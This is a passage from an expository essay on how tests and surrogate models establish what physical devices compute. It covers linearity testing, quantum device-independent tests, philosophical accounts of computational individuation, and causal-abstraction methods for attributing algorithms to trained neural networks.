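aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ

which also holds for remainders. Suppose a device reports that 3⁵ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The checker picks another exponent at random, say 2, and asks for 3² and 3⁷. The device correctly gives 2 and 3. But 4 × 2 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1, not 3, so something is wrong. With the true remainder for 3⁵, which is 5, the two sides agree.

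This catches the error only if the device is right about the other two powers, so the checker must first establish that the device is right for most exponents. It can't calculate the powers itself, because that would take as long as the original problem, so it tests very short exponents directly, uses the device's answers for those to test exponents twice as long, and so on. An exponent of 2,048 binary digits takes 11 doublings. The checker's work grows with the number of doublings, while the work of the fastest known method for finding the power grows with the number of digits.

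In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) proposed building checkers into hardware and software to catch arithmetic errors as they happen. For division, the natural check is to multiply the quotient by the divisor and compare the result with the dividend. This would have caught a wrong Pentium answer even if no one knew about the missing table entries.

### The linearity test

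Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test that needs no correct answers at all. It applies to a black box that takes n binary digits and returns one. A function f of this kind is *linear* if

f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y)

for all inputs x and y, where ⊕ means XOR, applied digit by digit to longer strings. The linear functions are exactly those that take the XOR of some fixed set of the digits, so XOR itself is linear and AND is not. Each round of the test has three steps:

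1. Pick x and y independently, with every string equally likely.
2. Ask the box for f(x), f(y) and f(x ⊕ y).
3. Accept if f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y).

If the box passes a round with probability at least 1 − ε, it agrees with some linear function on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all inputs. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give a short proof. For each set S of digit positions, let c(S) be the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with the XOR of the digits in S, minus the fraction on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers always add up to 1, and the chance of passing a round is

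½ + ½ Σ c(S)³

If this is at least 1 − ε, then the sum of the cubes is at least 1 − 2ε. Since the squares sum to 1, the sum of the cubes can't exceed the largest c(S). So c(S) is at least 1 − 2ε for some S, and f disagrees with the corresponding linear function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

For example, an AND gate agrees with each of "always 0", the first digit and the second digit on three of the four inputs, so c is ½ for each. It agrees with XOR on only one input, so c is −½. The cubes of these four values add up to ¼, so the gate passes a round with probability ⅝. A tester would expect to catch it within a few rounds.

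If a box takes 64 binary digits as input, 300 rounds without a failure, which take 900 questions, show at 95% confidence that it agrees with some linear function on about 99% of its 2⁶⁴ inputs. They don't show which linear function, since even a box that always returns 0 passes every round.

The test also makes it possible to correct the box's wrong answers. The linear function's value at x can be found by picking a random y and computing f(y) ⊕ f(x ⊕ y). O'Donnell and Tan show that this is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε for every x, even where the box is always wrong, because each of the two queries is a random input. With ε = 1%, a single attempt is right at least 98% of the time, and the majority of three attempts at least 99.8%. Applying the method to the n strings that contain a single 1 reveals which digits the function uses.

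All of this assumes that the box computes a fixed function, so that its answer to a question doesn't depend on the time or on earlier questions. Suppose a box ignores its inputs, gives random answers to the first two questions of each round, and answers the third with the XOR of its first two answers. It passes every round without computing any function of its input. Mixing questions from many rounds exposes it, but shuffling the three questions within a round doesn't, because the relation is the same in any order. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) treats programs that adapt to earlier questions as a separate problem. A material can cause similar trouble just by warming up between questions.

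The guarantee also applies to inputs in which 0 and 1 are equally likely. If each bit of a user's inputs has only a 10% chance of being 1, a box could pass the test and still be wrong on most of those inputs. The test can't just draw x and y from such inputs, because each bit of x ⊕ y would then have an 18% chance of being 1. Khot and Mittal (2025) study tests for such inputs in *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime*. Four questions per round are enough to recognise a function that is nearly linear. Detecting even a weak resemblance to a linear function takes 11 questions per round in this example, compared with three when 0 and 1 are equally likely.

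### Quantum devices

A *device-independent* test draws conclusions about a quantum device from its inputs and outputs, without any model of its parts. The standard example uses two devices that can't communicate. In each round, one receives a random digit x and returns a digit a, and the other receives y and returns b. They win the round if

a ⊕ b = x AND y

If each device's answers are fixed in advance, the pair can win for at most three of the four possible inputs. To win for all four, a ⊕ b would have to equal 0 for three of the inputs and 1 for the fourth. But each fixed answer appears in two of these four equations, so the XOR of the left-hand sides is 0, while the XOR of the right-hand sides is 1. Adding randomness can't raise the average above 75%. Devices that share entangled particles can win about 85% of the time, because their measurement results are correlated in ways that no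 fixed answers can reproduce.

A win rate reliably above 75% therefore certifies entanglement. A rate close to the maximum also identifies the kind of entangled state and the measurements used, because essentially only one combination can produce it. Theorists have used this result to design protocols that check whole quantum computations.

Testing still relies on several physical assumptions. The devices must not exchange signals during a round, which experimenters can enforce by placing them far enough apart that light can't travel between them in time. The questions must be random and unrelated to the devices' internal states. The conclusions about particular states and measurements also assume that quantum theory is correct. Some protocols use a single device and, instead of requiring separation, assume that the device can't break a certain kind of encryption.

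### A neural network in place of the device

Most tasks have neither easily checked answers nor an identity like the one for linear functions. Researchers can instead measure a device thoroughly and fit a neural network to the results. This *surrogate model* predicts the device's output for new inputs. It is phenomenological, meaning it contains no account of the physics, but its error can be measured.

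*Dopant Network Processing Units* (2020) describes a surrogate model of a patch of silicon 300 nanometres across, in which electrons hop between scattered boron atoms. Seven electrodes receive voltages and an eighth outputs a current. Researchers first configured such devices by evolution in materio, an evolutionary search that tests each candidate set of voltages on the chip itself. With a surrogate model, they can search for the voltages in software and test only the result on the device.

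The team collected 4.5 million input-output pairs, with five of the voltages between −1.2 and 0.6 volts and two between −0.7 and 0.3 volts. On 450,000 separate samples, the surrogate's root-mean-square error was 1.4 nanoamperes, or 0.35% of the current's range. The prediction was therefore off by 14 nanoamperes or more for at most 1% of those samples, since a larger share would have pushed the root-mean-square error above 1.4 nanoamperes.

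Even with an average error this small, the surrogate can do things that the device can't. The team tested how many points in a plane each could label with 0s and 1s in every possible way. The surrogate managed six points and the device five, because noise blurred distinctions that the surrogate could use. In another task, two classes of points lay only 6.25 millivolts apart. The best solution for a single device reached about 85% accuracy in the surrogate but 77% in hardware tests. To find solutions that would also work on the device, the team added noise to the surrogate during training, with a variance equal to the surrogate's mean squared error.

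The tolerable error depends on the use. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) estimates that training its electronic network accurately through a software model would require that model to be accurate to about 0.1%, because small deviations compound across a network.

A surrogate is also reliable only within the range of its training data. *Critical nonlinear aspects of hopping transport for reconfigurable logic* (2023) uses a surrogate fitted to a real dopant device as the reference for testing a physical simulation of hopping electrons. It keeps the voltages within the surrogate's training range to avoid extrapolation. Such a surrogate has no input for temperature or the device's age, and a network that maps present voltages to present current can't represent any effect of earlier inputs.

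A surrogate model of one device may not suit another. In *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (van den Belt, Escudero and colleagues, 2026), an optimiser chose which electrodes of similar silicon devices should carry the data. It favoured different electrodes for the same task when it used models calibrated to two different devices. A manufacturer who relied on surrogates alone would have to measure every device, and measure it again whenever there was reason to think it had drifted.

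### What remains to be assumed

| Kind of task | What tests show | What users must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Few inputs, all tested | Every answer was right in the conditions and order of the test | Conditions that matter stay the same, and no untested history changes the output |
| Many inputs, sampled | 300 trials without failure put the error rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence | Future inputs come from the same distribution, and the device has not changed |
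| Material configured on examples | The material is right on the examples checked individually; fresh examples give the sampling bound | For all other instances, the same as for sampling |
| Answers that users can check | This answer is right | The equipment that does the checking works |
| Linear functions | The box agrees with some linear function on most inputs, and users can correct its errors | Answers don't depend on time or on earlier questions |
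| Separated quantum devices | The devices share entanglement, and a near-maximal score identifies the state and measurements | No signals pass between the devices, the questions are random, and quantum theory holds for the stronger claims |
| Device with a surrogate | The surrogate has a known average error within the measured range | Inputs stay within that range, and the device has not drifted |

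## What fixes which function a device computes

Testers can know exactly how a gate behaves without knowing which function it computes. Suppose a gate has two inputs and one output, and every voltage in it is either low (1 to 4 volts) or high (5 to 9 volts). In years of tests, under every condition its owners care about, the output has been high when both inputs were high and low otherwise. The gate computes AND if high stands for 1 and low for 0, but OR if the labels are swapped.

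| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Function | | AND | OR |

A logic gate that people usually say computes AND can just as well be used for OR, as Fresco and Miłkowski observe in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*. Philosophers call this *computational indeterminacy*.

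AND and OR are *duals*: swapping 0 and 1 throughout the table for one gives the table for the other. Of the sixteen functions of two digits, only four are their own duals, and each of those copies or reverses one digit and ignores the other. Every gate that uses both of its inputs therefore computes a different function when the labels are swapped. Some three-input gates are exceptions. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) mentions the majority function, which outputs whichever digit most of its inputs have. Swapping the labels turns two 1s and a 0 into two 0s and a 1, and the output changes from 1 to 0, which is still the majority. The same holds for every row, so the table stays the same.

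Giving each wire its own convention allows more readings. The gate above can then compute any of the eight functions with a single 1 or a single 0 in the output column, but never XOR. A forum post, *Pondering computation in the real world*, relabels only the outputs of a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits and shows the sum on two lamps. Swapping the lamps' labels makes 0 + 1 come out as 2 and 1 + 1 come out as 1, although the circuit hasn't changed. The post concludes that a computation can't depend on a system's dynamics alone. One commenter replied that such labels are arbitrary, so both versions should count as the same calculation.

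### Three levels

Shagrir's gate has three voltage levels and computes AND or OR depending on which voltages count as 1. The levels can be grouped differently as well as labelled differently. Fresco and colleagues discuss a version whose output drives a robot arm, in which low is 1 to 2 volts, medium is 3 to 4 and high is 5 to 6.

| Inputs, in either order | Output | Arm movement | If medium and high are 1 | If only high is 1 |
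|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | under 45° | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 45° to 90° | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | medium | 45° to 90° | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| medium, medium | medium | 45° to 90° | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| medium, high | medium | 45° to 90° | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| high, high | high | over 90° | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Function | | | OR | AND |

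Two readings of a device can assign it the same function but differ on what it is computing at a given moment. Shagrir describes a gate that computes AND whether 1 means "above 2.5 volts" or "above 5 volts". When both inputs and the output are at 3 volts, the gate is computing 1 AND 1 on the first reading and 0 AND 0 on the second.

Not every pair of functions can share a device in this way. Shagrir also proposes a gate that computes XOR if 1 means "above 5 volts" and NAND, the opposite of AND, if 1 means "above 2.5 volts". If this gate receives 3 volts on one input and 6 on the other, exactly one input is 1 for XOR, so the output has to be above 5 volts, but both inputs are 1 for NAND, so the output has to be below 2.5. No gate can do both, so the proposal works only if voltages between 2.5 and 5 never reach the inputs. XOR and OR, a pair that Fresco and colleagues mention, can share a three-level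 gate without this conflict.

Causal conditions do not resolve either kind of ambiguity, even though they also cover inputs that never occur. "If both inputs had been 1, the output would have been 1" and "if both inputs had been 0, the output would have been 0" can describe the same physical fact about the two-level gate, so any experiment that confirms one reading also confirms the other. The robust mapping account, which compares the information in physical and computational states, can't separate the two readings because swapping labels preserves the information. In the three-level circuit, each grouping gives its own consistent table, as the last two columns show.

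### What the states represent

On semantic accounts, which Shagrir and Sprevak defend, the function a device computes depends on what its states represent. Fresco and colleagues explain that Shagrir distinguishes implementing a function, which does not involve meaning, from computing it, which does. The three-level circuit implements AND, OR and a three-valued function at once. On these accounts, the circuit computes OR if a medium output means "move the arm" and AND if it means "keep still".

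Meanings help less with the two-level gate. Suppose it controls a machine that may start only when both of its doors are shut. A high input means that a door is shut, and a high output means "start". The gate then follows the rule "start if both doors are shut", which is an AND. But a low input means that a door is open, and a low output means "don't start", so the gate also follows the rule "don't start if either door is open", which is an OR. Both rules give the voltages the same meanings. A defender of the semantic account could reply that the voltages must represent the digits themselves. This works for a calculator, whose designers assigned digits to voltages, but the designers of the machine with the doors need not have assigned any.

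Fresco and colleagues object that semantic accounts assume more than they need. A main reason for appealing to representation was to resolve indeterminacy about which function a device computes, and they think biological or engineered functions can do this without it. Hearts and wings have functions but represent nothing. A semanticist might answer that the most popular naturalistic theory of representation derives meanings from functions, so appealing to functions may bring meanings back in. Fresco and colleagues reply that most versions of that theory require something further for representation, such as a sender and a receiver, or the ability to track one distant object through several cues.

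Thompson is the obvious source of meaning for his chip's states. Five volts came to mean one of the tones because he read the output that way. If the states get their meanings only from people, the semantic account gives a clear answer about the chip's inputs and outputs but none about its interior, where nobody has assigned any meanings. A theory on which states acquire meanings from their causes or history might also give an answer about the interior, but we would have to find the states there before we could apply it.

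### What the device is for

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account tries to explain computation without appealing to representation. Coelho Mollo defends a version of it in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*. On this account, a computing system is a mechanism (an organised set of parts that produces some phenomenon), and one of its purposes is to compute. A heart that beats at random intervals fails at its purpose, even though its beating has causes. Changes in the climate can alter the water cycle without making it fail, because it has parts and causes but no purpose.

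Computing means manipulating states by a rule that responds only to how the states vary along certain dimensions, whatever they are made of. Such states are called *medium-independent*. Coelho Mollo compares this with corkscrews, which can be metal, plastic or wood and come in several designs, but must all be strong enough to pull out a cork. A part of a digital computer only has to settle into one of two distinguishable classes of state, which could be two ranges of voltage or the presence and absence of a beer can. Digestion limits its materials more tightly than computing does, because a system has to break down food to digest, even though someone can describe the stages abstractly.

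Piccinini regards the choice between AND and OR in the two-level gate as a matter of labelling, which he argues does not change how a device works or what it can do. He responds to the harder case of the three-level circuit by arguing that a device's function depends on how it interacts with its immediate surroundings, which for a nervous system means the sense receptors and muscle fibres. Fresco and colleagues point out that this does not settle the matter, because the arm moves through the same angles whichever function people attribute to the circuit.

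Piccinini also argues that a computing system usually performs its "maximal task", which uses all its distinct inputs and outputs. The circuit would then compute the three-valued function. Fresco and colleagues doubt this principle because a processor's arithmetic unit typically has more inputs than it needs for choosing among its operations, and natural selection often leaves organisms with less than optimal designs. Shagrir makes the related point that if a mind required the most detailed automaton that a brain implements, a person could stop having a mind because some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

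Fresco and colleagues instead look beyond a device's inner workings and immediate surroundings when these don't settle which function it computes. They imagine a plankton with two sensors that each register no light, dim light or bright light. The animal drifts when both sensors register no light, swims upwards when both register bright light, and otherwise moves sideways, so its nervous system has the same table as the three-level circuit. If the system persisted because swimming up in bright light brought the animal to food near the surface, it computes AND, with bright light and upward movement as 1. If it persisted because moving in any light took the animal away from its competitors, it computes OR. The system can also acquire both functions and perform each in its own context.

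This makes computing depend on things outside the computer. Fresco and colleagues consider plankton that move to a new environment, where the part of the nervous system that used the AND output still helps them survive but no longer responds to that output. Fresco and colleagues accept that the visual system then stops computing, even though the animals' physical structure hasn't changed.

In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst argues against Shagrir's and Sprevak's case for representation. He identifies a device's digits by their physical structure alone, without appealing to the device's surroundings. On this view, the two-level gate performs one computation on low and high voltages, which can be described as either AND or OR. Coelho Mollo objects to tying computations to particular physical quantities, because an electronic gate and a hydraulic gate could then never perform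 the same computation.

Dewhurst could reply that two gates are equivalent if their tables have the same pattern. But the tables of the gates sold as AND and OR also have the same pattern, since exchanging "high" and "low" turns each into the other, and replacing one gate with the other would break most circuits. The two gates usually share a circuit, where a high voltage has to mean the same thing from one wire to the next, so the difference between them lies in how each relates to the rest of the circuit.

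### How people use it

On user-based accounts, a device computes what people use it to compute. Wiggershaus's *Implementation-as* develops this idea, which is close to Fletcher's version of AR theory, from an account of how scientists use models. One of its examples is the MONIAC, a machine about two metres tall that models a national economy with coloured water. Its users interpret the flow of water as the exchange of commodities and need a *key* to convert one into the other. The pumps and tanks do not determine the key, so a litre might stand for a million pounds when users are modelling Britain and five million dollars when they are modelling the United States.

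In *Abstract Procedures and the Physical World*, Schweizer and Jablonski (2013) draw the stronger conclusion that no physical system computes in itself, and that observers ascribe computation to systems for their own purposes. They judge these ascriptions by usefulness rather than truth, and consider them extremely useful for engineered computers.

Curtis-Trudel argues in *Computation in Context* that computational descriptions are relative to a labelling scheme, which the context of an inquiry can supply, and that a description can be informative once the scheme is in place. The paper uses an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. If someone hands over a pile of playing cards and asks how many there are, the answer could be 52 or 1, depending on whether the question is about cards or packs. Once the question is about cards, 51 is wrong. Observers of the two-level gate are similarly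 constrained, because a user who has decided that high means 1 can't also decide that the gate computes XOR.

Coelho Mollo's *Against Computational Perspectivalism* also objects that if one person's interests are enough to make a device a computer, the same device can be computing one function correctly and any number of others incorrectly, depending on who is looking. Admitting only the perspectives of established sciences, which share standards of evidence and explanation, avoids this problem but leaves the success of those perspectives to be explained. If they succeed because they capture real features of the devices, then those features determine what the devices compute, and the perspectives are only a way to find out what that is.

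He also objects that if computing exists only for observers, it can't be part of what makes anyone an observer, so the account rules out a computational theory of mind before considering any evidence. Some defenders of these accounts accept that result. The objection has little force for a tone discriminator, since its users could think before it existed.

A user-based account applies easily to evolved devices. Harding and Miller chose the encoding and decoding, and the liquid crystal computed the resulting function when its readings were right. We can apply the account without knowing how the liquid crystal worked or where it came from.

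### What the search selected

An evolved device may also have a function that doesn't depend on its present use. On *selected-effects* theories, a part's function is the effect of earlier parts of its kind that explains why such parts still exist. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping kept the ancestors of present animals alive. The noise hearts make didn't keep those ancestors alive, so making it is not a function.

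Thompson's search worked the same way, with strings of bits in place of animals and scores in place of survival. Thompson chose what would count as success, whereas nobody did so for hearts, but this difference need not matter on selected-effects theories. Coelho Mollo notes that on such theories an artefact's function can come from a person's choice among designs or from trial and error, as well as from natural selection. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, proposes a single analysis for functions that come from Darwinian evolution and from human intention. That analysis would suit the chip, which came from both an evolutionary search and Thompson's intention.

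The comparison with hearts fails because of what was inherited. An animal's offspring grow new hearts, but in Thompson's experiment only the strings reproduced, and every circuit ran on the same corner of the same chip. If the search gave anything a function, it was the winning string as loaded onto that piece of silicon.

The theory also distinguishes between parts of the circuit. The search passed on the bits for every cell, including the unnecessary ones. If those cells never helped a circuit score, they have no function, just as making noise is not a function of the heart. Thompson could find out which cells mattered without knowing how any of them worked.

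Even a circuit's whole history does not fully determine which function it computes. The fitness test fixed the input encoding before the search began, because every circuit received the same two tones. But it left the output decoding undetermined, because both voltage conventions earned the same score. Selection therefore could not favour either convention, just as nothing in the two-level gate favours AND over OR. Harding and Miller's score, by contrast, rewarded only one convention.

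The history also supports two answers about the inputs. Thompson wanted a circuit that told frequencies apart, but the one he got responds to the length of the high part of the wave. If the chip received a 1 kHz wave whose high parts lasted only 0.05 milliseconds, as they do in the 10 kHz test tone, it would probably respond as it does to 10 kHz. That response would be a mistake if the chip's function is what Thompson intended, but correct if its function is the effect that earned its ancestors their scores.

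Intention and selection had already diverged earlier in the work, when a flaw in the scoring led the search to keep circuits that only connected the input to the output. Under a strictly applied selected-effects theory, the function of those circuits was to pass the tone to the measuring instrument. That seems a reasonable description of why the search kept them, but nobody would conclude that they were faulty tone discriminators.

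### The same chip by accident, or in a new job

Suppose a burst of electrical interference, rather than an evolutionary search, wrote Thompson's 1,800 bits into the same corner of the same chip. The odds against this are about 10⁵⁴² to 1, but the resulting circuit would behave exactly like the evolved one. Or suppose a laboratory used the evolved circuit as a temperature alarm. The circuit's output flickers at temperatures outside the range in which it evolved, so the laboratory could play both tones and treat any flicker as a warning.

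| What fixes the function | Evolved chip, telling tones apart | Accidental copy that nobody uses | Evolved chip as a temperature alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection history | A flicker is a malfunction | No function, so no malfunction | A flicker is still a malfunction |
| Contribution to someone's goals | A flicker is a malfunction | No function yet | A flicker in the heat is a success |
| Present use | A flicker is an error | Nothing to get wrong | A flicker in the heat is a success |
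| Physical structure alone | No standard of error | No standard of error | No standard of error |

Fresco and colleagues discuss a biological version of the accidental copy, in which a physical duplicate of a plankton's nerve circuit suddenly appears inside an animal of the same species and starts to use the visual system's output for OR. They hold that the visual system does not at first have the function of computing OR, even though it has that function in a physically identical animal with the right ancestors. It can acquire the function if the new circuit keeps using the output in a way that helps the animal. By the same reasoning, the temperature alarm could acquire a second function if the laboratory kept the chip because its warnings were reliable.

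Goal-contribution theories (second row of the table) define a function as a regular contribution to an organism's goals, including the goals of people who use an artefact. *Teleological Functions*, a blog post defending this approach, argues that it allows for malfunction without appealing to a history of selection, which neuroscientists usually don't know. Thompson's chip presents the opposite problem, since we have a record of its history but not of its mechanism.

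Failing to compute is different from computing incorrectly. Coelho Mollo's example of incorrect computing is a word processor that displays "s" when someone presses "a". If the computer's microprocessors stop working, it isn't computing at all. The evolved chip would compute incorrectly if it gave a steady 5 volts for the wrong tone, and it would stop computing if someone cut its power. The flicker is harder to classify. The output is right most of the time, so whether the flicker counts as an error depends on how long the user waits before reading the output.

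### Which accounts need a physical model

Most of these accounts can assign a function to a device without a physical model of it. A user knows which tones went in and how people read the output. A historian of the experiment can consult the scoring rule and the record of the search. The semantic account also needs no physical model for inputs and outputs whose meanings people chose. Describing the device's components does require some knowledge of what is inside, because one must identify which internal states carry meanings or count as digits.

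The mechanistic account requires knowledge of a device's mechanism even to call it a computer, because the mechanism determines whether the device follows a rule that depends only on how its states vary, not on what they are made of. Coelho Mollo sees a difficulty for the account as a whole. Hearts and circuits get their functions from what their particular materials do, so it's not clear how any function could be medium-independent. For designed computers, he answers that the designers start from a plan of logic gates and memory that doesn't mention materials, then choose materials that can carry it out. For brains, he appeals to functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind is the pattern of causes and effects in it, whatever it is made of.

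Neither answer covers Thompson's chip, because its circuit was not built to a plan and telling two tones apart is not the work of a mind. The fitness test may partly take the place of a plan, because it scored only the difference between average outputs and would have rewarded any circuit that produced that difference, however it worked. This makes the task largely independent of the medium, but it does not show that the circuit performs the task by a rule of the required kind.

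Medium independence requires that a device in another material could count as doing the same thing because its states vary and affect one another in the same way. It does not require a design to work unchanged in every material. The circuit's dependence on unconnected cells and on one particular piece of silicon therefore does not rule out medium independence. A laptop's processor also depends on its material and temperature, since nobody could copy it in brass without a complete redesign and it fails if it gets too hot.

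By that standard, much of the chip may qualify. The two-state description of its response to pulses could also describe a device made of gears. The unconnected cells affect the timing of signals, and signals in other materials can have timing too. The doubtful part is whatever retains the length of the pulse. If the analysts' guess about stray capacitance is right, the chip stores the length as an amount of charge, and a leaking tank could store it as a water level. If the effect instead depends on some property of the silicon that nobody can describe as one quantity varying with another, that step would be more like what a stomach does than what a logic gate does.

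## Attributing algorithms to trained neural networks

A trained neural network has no part that researchers cannot inspect, unlike Thompson's chip, in which nobody can find what retains the length of a pulse. Each artificial neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a simple function. Researchers can read every weight, record every intermediate number (called an activation), overwrite any of these numbers during a run, and repeat a run exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that neuroscientists do not have this kind of access to brains.

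Training a neural network resembles evolution in materio because it rewards outputs. It gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones, but nobody specifies how the network should produce them. A complete list of the weights can contain billions of numbers without giving a reader any idea how the network gets from a question to an answer.

Few people dispute that a trained neural network computes, since it usually runs on an ordinary computer and its engineers fix the encoding of inputs and outputs before training. Which algorithm it runs is an open question. The network's own arithmetic is a correct but unhelpful answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. Researchers want a shorter algorithm whose steps people can follow. For example, *Arithmetic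 in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) attributes base-10 addition to the language model Llama when it reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle.

A claim that a trained network implements a particular algorithm needs an *alignment map*, a function that maps the network's internal states to the variables of the proposed algorithm. Nobody could supply this further decoding for the inside of Thompson's chip.

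### Swapping states between inputs

A common test case comes from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being the same or different. Two stars and two moons get the answer yes. So do a star with a moon and a sun with a cloud, because neither pair matches. Two stars followed by a sun and a cloud get the answer no. If the objects are w, x, y and z, the task is to decide whether

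(w = x) = (y = z)

The natural algorithm compares w with x and stores the result as L, compares y with z and stores the result as R, then checks whether L and R agree. A second algorithm computes L, then does everything else in one step. A third copies w and does all the comparing at the end. On any given input, all three algorithms give the same answer.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a three-layer network that did the task perfectly, even for objects it had not met in training. To find out whether it ran the natural algorithm, they used *causal abstraction*, a relation in which changing the variables of an algorithm matches changing the corresponding parts of the network. The test swaps an internal state between two inputs:

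1. Choose a base input, such as A, A, B, B, and a source input, such as C, D, E, E.
2. In the algorithm, replace the base's L ("same") with the source's L ("different"). R is still "same", so the answer changes from yes to no.
3. In the network, run the source and record the activations that supposedly hold L. Then run the base, overwrite those activations with the recorded ones, and let the later layers finish.
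4. Check whether the network also answers no.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Guessing would score about 50% on this task.

Thompson's clamping test could show only which cells mattered, but here the algorithm predicts the result of every swap. This is close to Chalmers's requirement that the parts of a combinatorial automaton influence one another according to a table.

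### Rotating the coordinates

A variable of the algorithm need not occupy neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND. Its two hidden neurons have the activations

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose that h₁ holds the first digit, and take 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source. Swapping the first digit turns the base into 1, 1, so the algorithm answers "true". But in the network, the swap puts the source's h₁ of 0.60 beside the base's h₂ of 0.94. The total is 1.54, and the network answers "false".

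The swap fails because each neuron mixes both digits. The two equations describe a 20-degree rotation, so rotating the activations back recovers the digits. If the experimenter rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate and reapplies the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the network outputs "true". All the other swaps then match too.

For the equality network, nobody knew the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues searched for it using distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and gradually adjusts the rotation to make the swaps match as often as possible. With the learned rotation, the natural algorithm scored 100% in the first layer. Matching its variables to groups of neurons scored at most 60% in a direct search, and 73% with the groups closest to the learned rotation. The rotated match fell to 67% or less in the second layer and to about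 chance in the third. The algorithm that copies w scored between 49% and 55% throughout. The rotated scores are biased upward because each is the best of three runs on the data used to fit the rotation.

Even a perfect score may not show which algorithm a network uses. The same paper examines BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For instance, if someone is talking in a taxi, then someone is talking in a car. A variable for "the first word implies the second" scored 100%. But Geiger and colleagues could split the coordinates that held this variable into one part for each word, and this split scored up to 98%. BERT had apparently stored the two words separately at that point, rather than the relation between them. A similar attempt to find the identity of w inside the equality network's L scored about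 50%, which suggests that this network had already made the comparison.

### Any algorithm, given a free choice of map

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, let it be any reversible function φ from a layer's activations to an equal number of new coordinates. A swap then takes the chosen coordinates from φ(source), keeps the rest from φ(base), and applies φ⁻¹ to get activations that the network can continue from. They prove that some φ gives a perfect match between the network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

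- The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless, as strings of text do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has room to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

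These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding. Transformers are the networks behind most language models. Some networks may be unable to produce certain answers from some layers, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Roughly, every input produces different activations, so φ can identify the input from them. It can then compute L and R, put each in its own coordinate, and keep a record of the input in the spare one. In the swap described earlier, the source's "different" ends up beside a record of A, A, B, B. No ordinary run produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused activations that make the later layers output "no". The network then gives the answer the algorithm requires, although the map does all the comparing.

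A layer that keeps all inputs distinct has the same role here as the tape recorder in Chalmers's result about finite-state automata. The maps also don't have to meet his requirement that each variable occupy a separate physical region. Each variable has its own coordinate, but φ may compute that coordinate from all the neurons in a layer.

### Networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. With rotations, the match declined in the third layer of an equality network, as it had in the original study. With a ten-layer neural network as the map, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the evidence about where the network makes its comparisons had depended on the use of rotations. The match for the algorithm that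 copies w stayed near 50%, probably because even this map was too limited.

They also tried networks with random weights, which cannot do the task and so fall outside the theorem. On the equality task, the most complex map still reached more than 80%.

A more realistic test used Pythia, a family of language models. In the task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, Kristi then gives something to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores whether the giver was the first or second person named, then picks the other person. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. With a complex map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of all four sizes.

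The maps achieved these scores on sentences outside their training data, so an ordinary held-out test did not expose the problem. It appeared in a stricter test, where the sentences used only names missing from the training sentences. The maps scored low on this test, so they had probably learned something about particular names.

An untrained network is a useful control for the same reason as a wave tank without water. If the analysis still gives the expected result, that result is poor evidence about what training produced. A similar problem arises with *probes*, small models trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to work out the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which the same probe must learn an arbitrary label for each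 word. These tasks serve the same purpose as shuffling the answers to test a reservoir's readout.

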